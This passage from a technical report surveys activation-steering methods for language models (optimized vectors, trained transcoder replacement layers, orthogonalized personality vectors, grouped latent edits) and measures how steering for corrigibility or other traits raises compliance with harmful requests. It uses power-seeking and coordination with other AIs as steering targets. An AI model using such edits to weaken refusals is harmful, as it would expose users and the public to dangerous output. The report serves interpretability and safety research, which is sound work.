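In Qwen, the optimized vector improved on the unsteered model in both respects, but its safety gain was 73% smaller than the refusal vector's. In Llama, the results were almost exactly halfway between those of the unsteered model and the ordinary vector (calculated here), so half the dose of the ordinary vector might have worked equally well.

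A first-order calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the later layers respond to an edit $s$ through the same Jacobian $J$ on every prompt. The loss is then $\|Js - Jv\|^2 + \lambda\|Js\|^2$, which is lowest when $Js = Jv/(1+\lambda)$. Dividing the original vector $v$ by $1+\lambda$ has the same effect. The optimization can separate the two behaviors only if the model responds to the edit differently on the two sets of prompts.

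### Changing the layer that receives the edit

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the model as well as the steering vector. They replace the MLP at the steered layer with a transcoder, the sparse substitute described earlier, and freeze the rest of the model. They then train the transcoder while a trial vector steers it. The loss rewards the target behavior under steering and penalizes changes in the model's responses to harmful requests while steering is on. It also penalizes changes when steering is off. After training, they freeze the transcoder, discard the trial vector and fit new steering vectors that act on 256 of the transcoder's latents.

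The target was again corrigibility. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The requests came from three datasets not used in training. In each cell, the first figure is for the original model and the second for the model with the replacement layer.

| Steering vector | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% / 10.9% | 17.2% / 16.3% | 10.9% / 11.1% |
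| Average difference | 45.9% / 14.5% | 25.8% / 14.4% | 32.8% / 12.3% |
| Optimized for the target only | 42.5% / 14.4% | 20.4% / 15.4% | 35.0% / 12.9% |
| OPIUM | 38.9% / 13.8% | 17.4% / 16.5% | 26.3% / 12.4% |

OPIUM protected the original Llama model but left large side effects in both Gemma models. With the replacement layer, even steering vectors built without regard to safety caused few additional harmful answers. The preference for corrigible answers was at most 1.3 points lower than in the original model with the same steering method, and it was higher in four of the nine comparisons.

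Part of that preference comes from training the replacement rather than from steering it. In Gemma 3 4B, the average-difference vector raised the preference by 3.2 points in the original model but by only 1.0 point in the replacement. Harmful compliance rose by about 10.8 points per point of intended change in the original model, compared with 3.5 in the replacement (calculated here). Steering was therefore more selective in the replacement, but also weaker.

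The protection covers harmful requests, which the training included. Other behaviors could still change under steering.

### Making steering vectors perpendicular

An approach that takes less computation is to make the steering vectors for different behaviors perpendicular to each other. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built vectors for five personality traits. The cosine between openness and extraversion was 0.68, and neuroticism had cosines of −0.41 to −0.55 with the other four. When they made all the vectors strictly perpendicular, steering became much weaker. They attribute this to the loss of shared components that the model needs to write coherently, and recommend separating only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

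Such a constraint would reduce the openness vector to the part perpendicular to the other four, which has only 65% of the original length (calculated here from the published cosines). Rescaling that part to the original length would still leave it pointing 49 degrees away from the original vector.

A follow-up, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), compared the original vectors with five adjusted versions. The strictest made all the vectors perpendicular by a symmetric method that does not depend on their order. This time steering kept its strength. In Llama 3 8B, the average difference in the target trait between positive and negative steering was 3.1 points on a five-point scale, both before and after the adjustment. But the largest change in a non-target trait fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 points on average in Llama, and from 2.6 to 2.2 in the second model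 (averages calculated here). Fluency also appeared to fall, though the unadjusted fluency scores came from the earlier study.

To protect a trait, an edit must be perpendicular to the trait's readout. An edit perpendicular to the trait's steering vector can still change the trait. Conversely, correlated steering vectors can have small side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, yet steering with the unadjusted nervousness vector changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

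*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) explains that edits at several layers can also interfere because each steering vector normally comes from unsteered activations. Once an edit at an earlier layer has shifted the activations, a later vector may no longer match its trait.

More favorable results come from Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, who steer two traits at once. Despite the title, their method does not make the edits themselves perpendicular. It keeps the original steering vectors $u_j$ and describes the part of the activation that lies in their span as $\sum_j z_j u_j$. The edit then sets each coordinate to a chosen value $t_j$:

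$$x' = x + \sum_j (t_j - z_j)\, u_j .$$

The readout for $z_j$ returns 1 for $u_j$ and 0 for the other steering vectors, like the separate readouts in the "cat" and "happy" example. "Orthogonal" refers to these coordinates.

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and traits such as power-seeking and coordination with other AIs. For ten pairs of traits with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, Ogasawara and colleagues varied the strength of one trait and measured how much the other's score varied. This variation was 1.51 with ordinary addition and fell to 0.83. The range over which they could control a trait roughly doubled.

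Much of this improvement comes from setting coordinates to fixed values instead of adding fixed amounts. When the researchers set the traits one after the other without the new coordinates, the variation was 0.98 for the first trait and 0.36 for the second, an average of 0.67, which is lower than 0.83. The particular advantage of the new coordinates is that the order no longer matters.

Both sets of results make sense if the component that two vectors share is part of each behavior. Take perpendicular unit directions $g$, $a$ and $b$, and let

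$$u_A = \frac{g + a}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_B = \frac{g + b}{\sqrt2} .$$

Making $u_A$ perpendicular to $u_B$ and restoring its length gives $0.41g + 0.82a - 0.41b$. This removes 42% of the shared component $g$, which can weaken behavior A or make the text less natural. It also reduces the component along $b$, which the original vector did not change. If behavior B depends on that component, the adjustment creates a new side effect. The method of Ogasawara and colleagues still adds $g$ in full with each vector but adjusts the doses to account for what the activation already contains.

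### Editing a whole family of latents

Splitting and absorption spread the content to be edited over several latents, so they require a different kind of selectivity. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, mentions a preliminary check in which ablating a single latent rarely changed a behavior known to depend on it. An obvious remedy is to edit all the latents that share the content.

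Suvorikova and colleagues model splitting as $\nu$ children replacing a parent latent that has direction $d$ and value $z$. The children all have direction $d$, and exactly one of them takes the value $z$ on each input. Ablating all the children then has the same effect as ablating the parent. But steering each child by $\alpha$ adds $\nu\alpha d$ in total, so one has to divide the dose by $\nu$ to match the original edit.

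In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested edits to a split family of latents to try to make Gemma 2 2B less toxic. They subtracted the direction of the most effective toxicity latent they had found. Toxicity scores, which range from 0 to 1, were on average 0.062 higher when that latent came from a dictionary of about 65,000 latents than when it came from one of about 16,000. Subtracting the sum of all the toxicity directions they had identified in the larger dictionary reduced the gap to 0.01 without making the text less fluent.

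The grouped edit was probably also larger. Goyal and colleagues identified three to eight latents per layer, added their unit vectors, and scaled the sum by the latents' average dose. If the directions are perpendicular, the sum is 1.7 to 2.8 times as long as a single unit vector, and positive overlaps make it longer (calculated for this report). Comparing grouped and single-latent edits of equal length would show how much of the improvement comes from editing the split feature's latents together.

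Absorption needs more care, because ablating a parent together with its absorbing children also removes the children's own content. A better edit removes only what the family writes along the parent's direction. Let latent 1 be the parent and let $F$ contain the parent and the latents that absorbed it. The edit is

$$x' = x - \Big(\sum_{i \in F} z_i\,(d_i \cdot d_1)\Big)\, d_1 .$$

In the earlier example of two perpendicular features, this removes the parent completely and leaves the child unchanged at every degree of absorption.

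The edit works less well if $d_1$ estimates the parent feature imperfectly. The main "starts with S" latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe. If it shares only the S direction with the "short" latent, the edit would remove only about $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the S content that the "short" latent writes. Using the probe direction as $d_1$ should work better, but it requires a labeled property.

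### Behaviors that depend on the same direction

If the target's readout is a linear combination of the protected readouts, $P v_t$ is zero and no fixed vector can change the target without changing a protected feature. As the readouts approach this condition, the length of the vector needed to change only the target by a given amount grows without limit. Moving the edit to another layer can reduce that length. But if the layers in between act as an invertible linear map, the move doesn't change whether the target's readout is a linear combination of the protected ones, so an isolated edit that is impossible at one layer is also impossible at the other.

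An edit that depends on the input can avoid interference when the target behavior and the behavior to be preserved occur in different contexts. Goyal and colleagues, for example, compared steering every token with steering only the inputs or tokens on which a toxicity latent fired. In GPT-2-small, strong steering on every token made nearly all the text incoherent. The conditional edits preserved fluency much better but reduced toxicity less.

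Conditional edits do not help when both behaviors must appear in the same answer. Aravindan and colleagues describe this problem for a vector that makes a model answer in another language. On harmful prompts, the model should refuse in the new language. But the protection term compares the model with its unsteered version, which refuses in English, so the term pushes the vector back toward English.

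Warmth and sycophancy are similarly hard to separate. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer and less sycophantic at once. Their method lowered the model's preference for sycophantic answers from 85% to 51.5%, but it also lowered the preference for warm answers from 61.5% to 43%. Ordinary vector addition lowered the preference for warm answers further, to 30%. Few of the examples used to build the two vectors had activations high on warmth and low on sycophancy, although the researchers had designed each dataset to vary only one trait.
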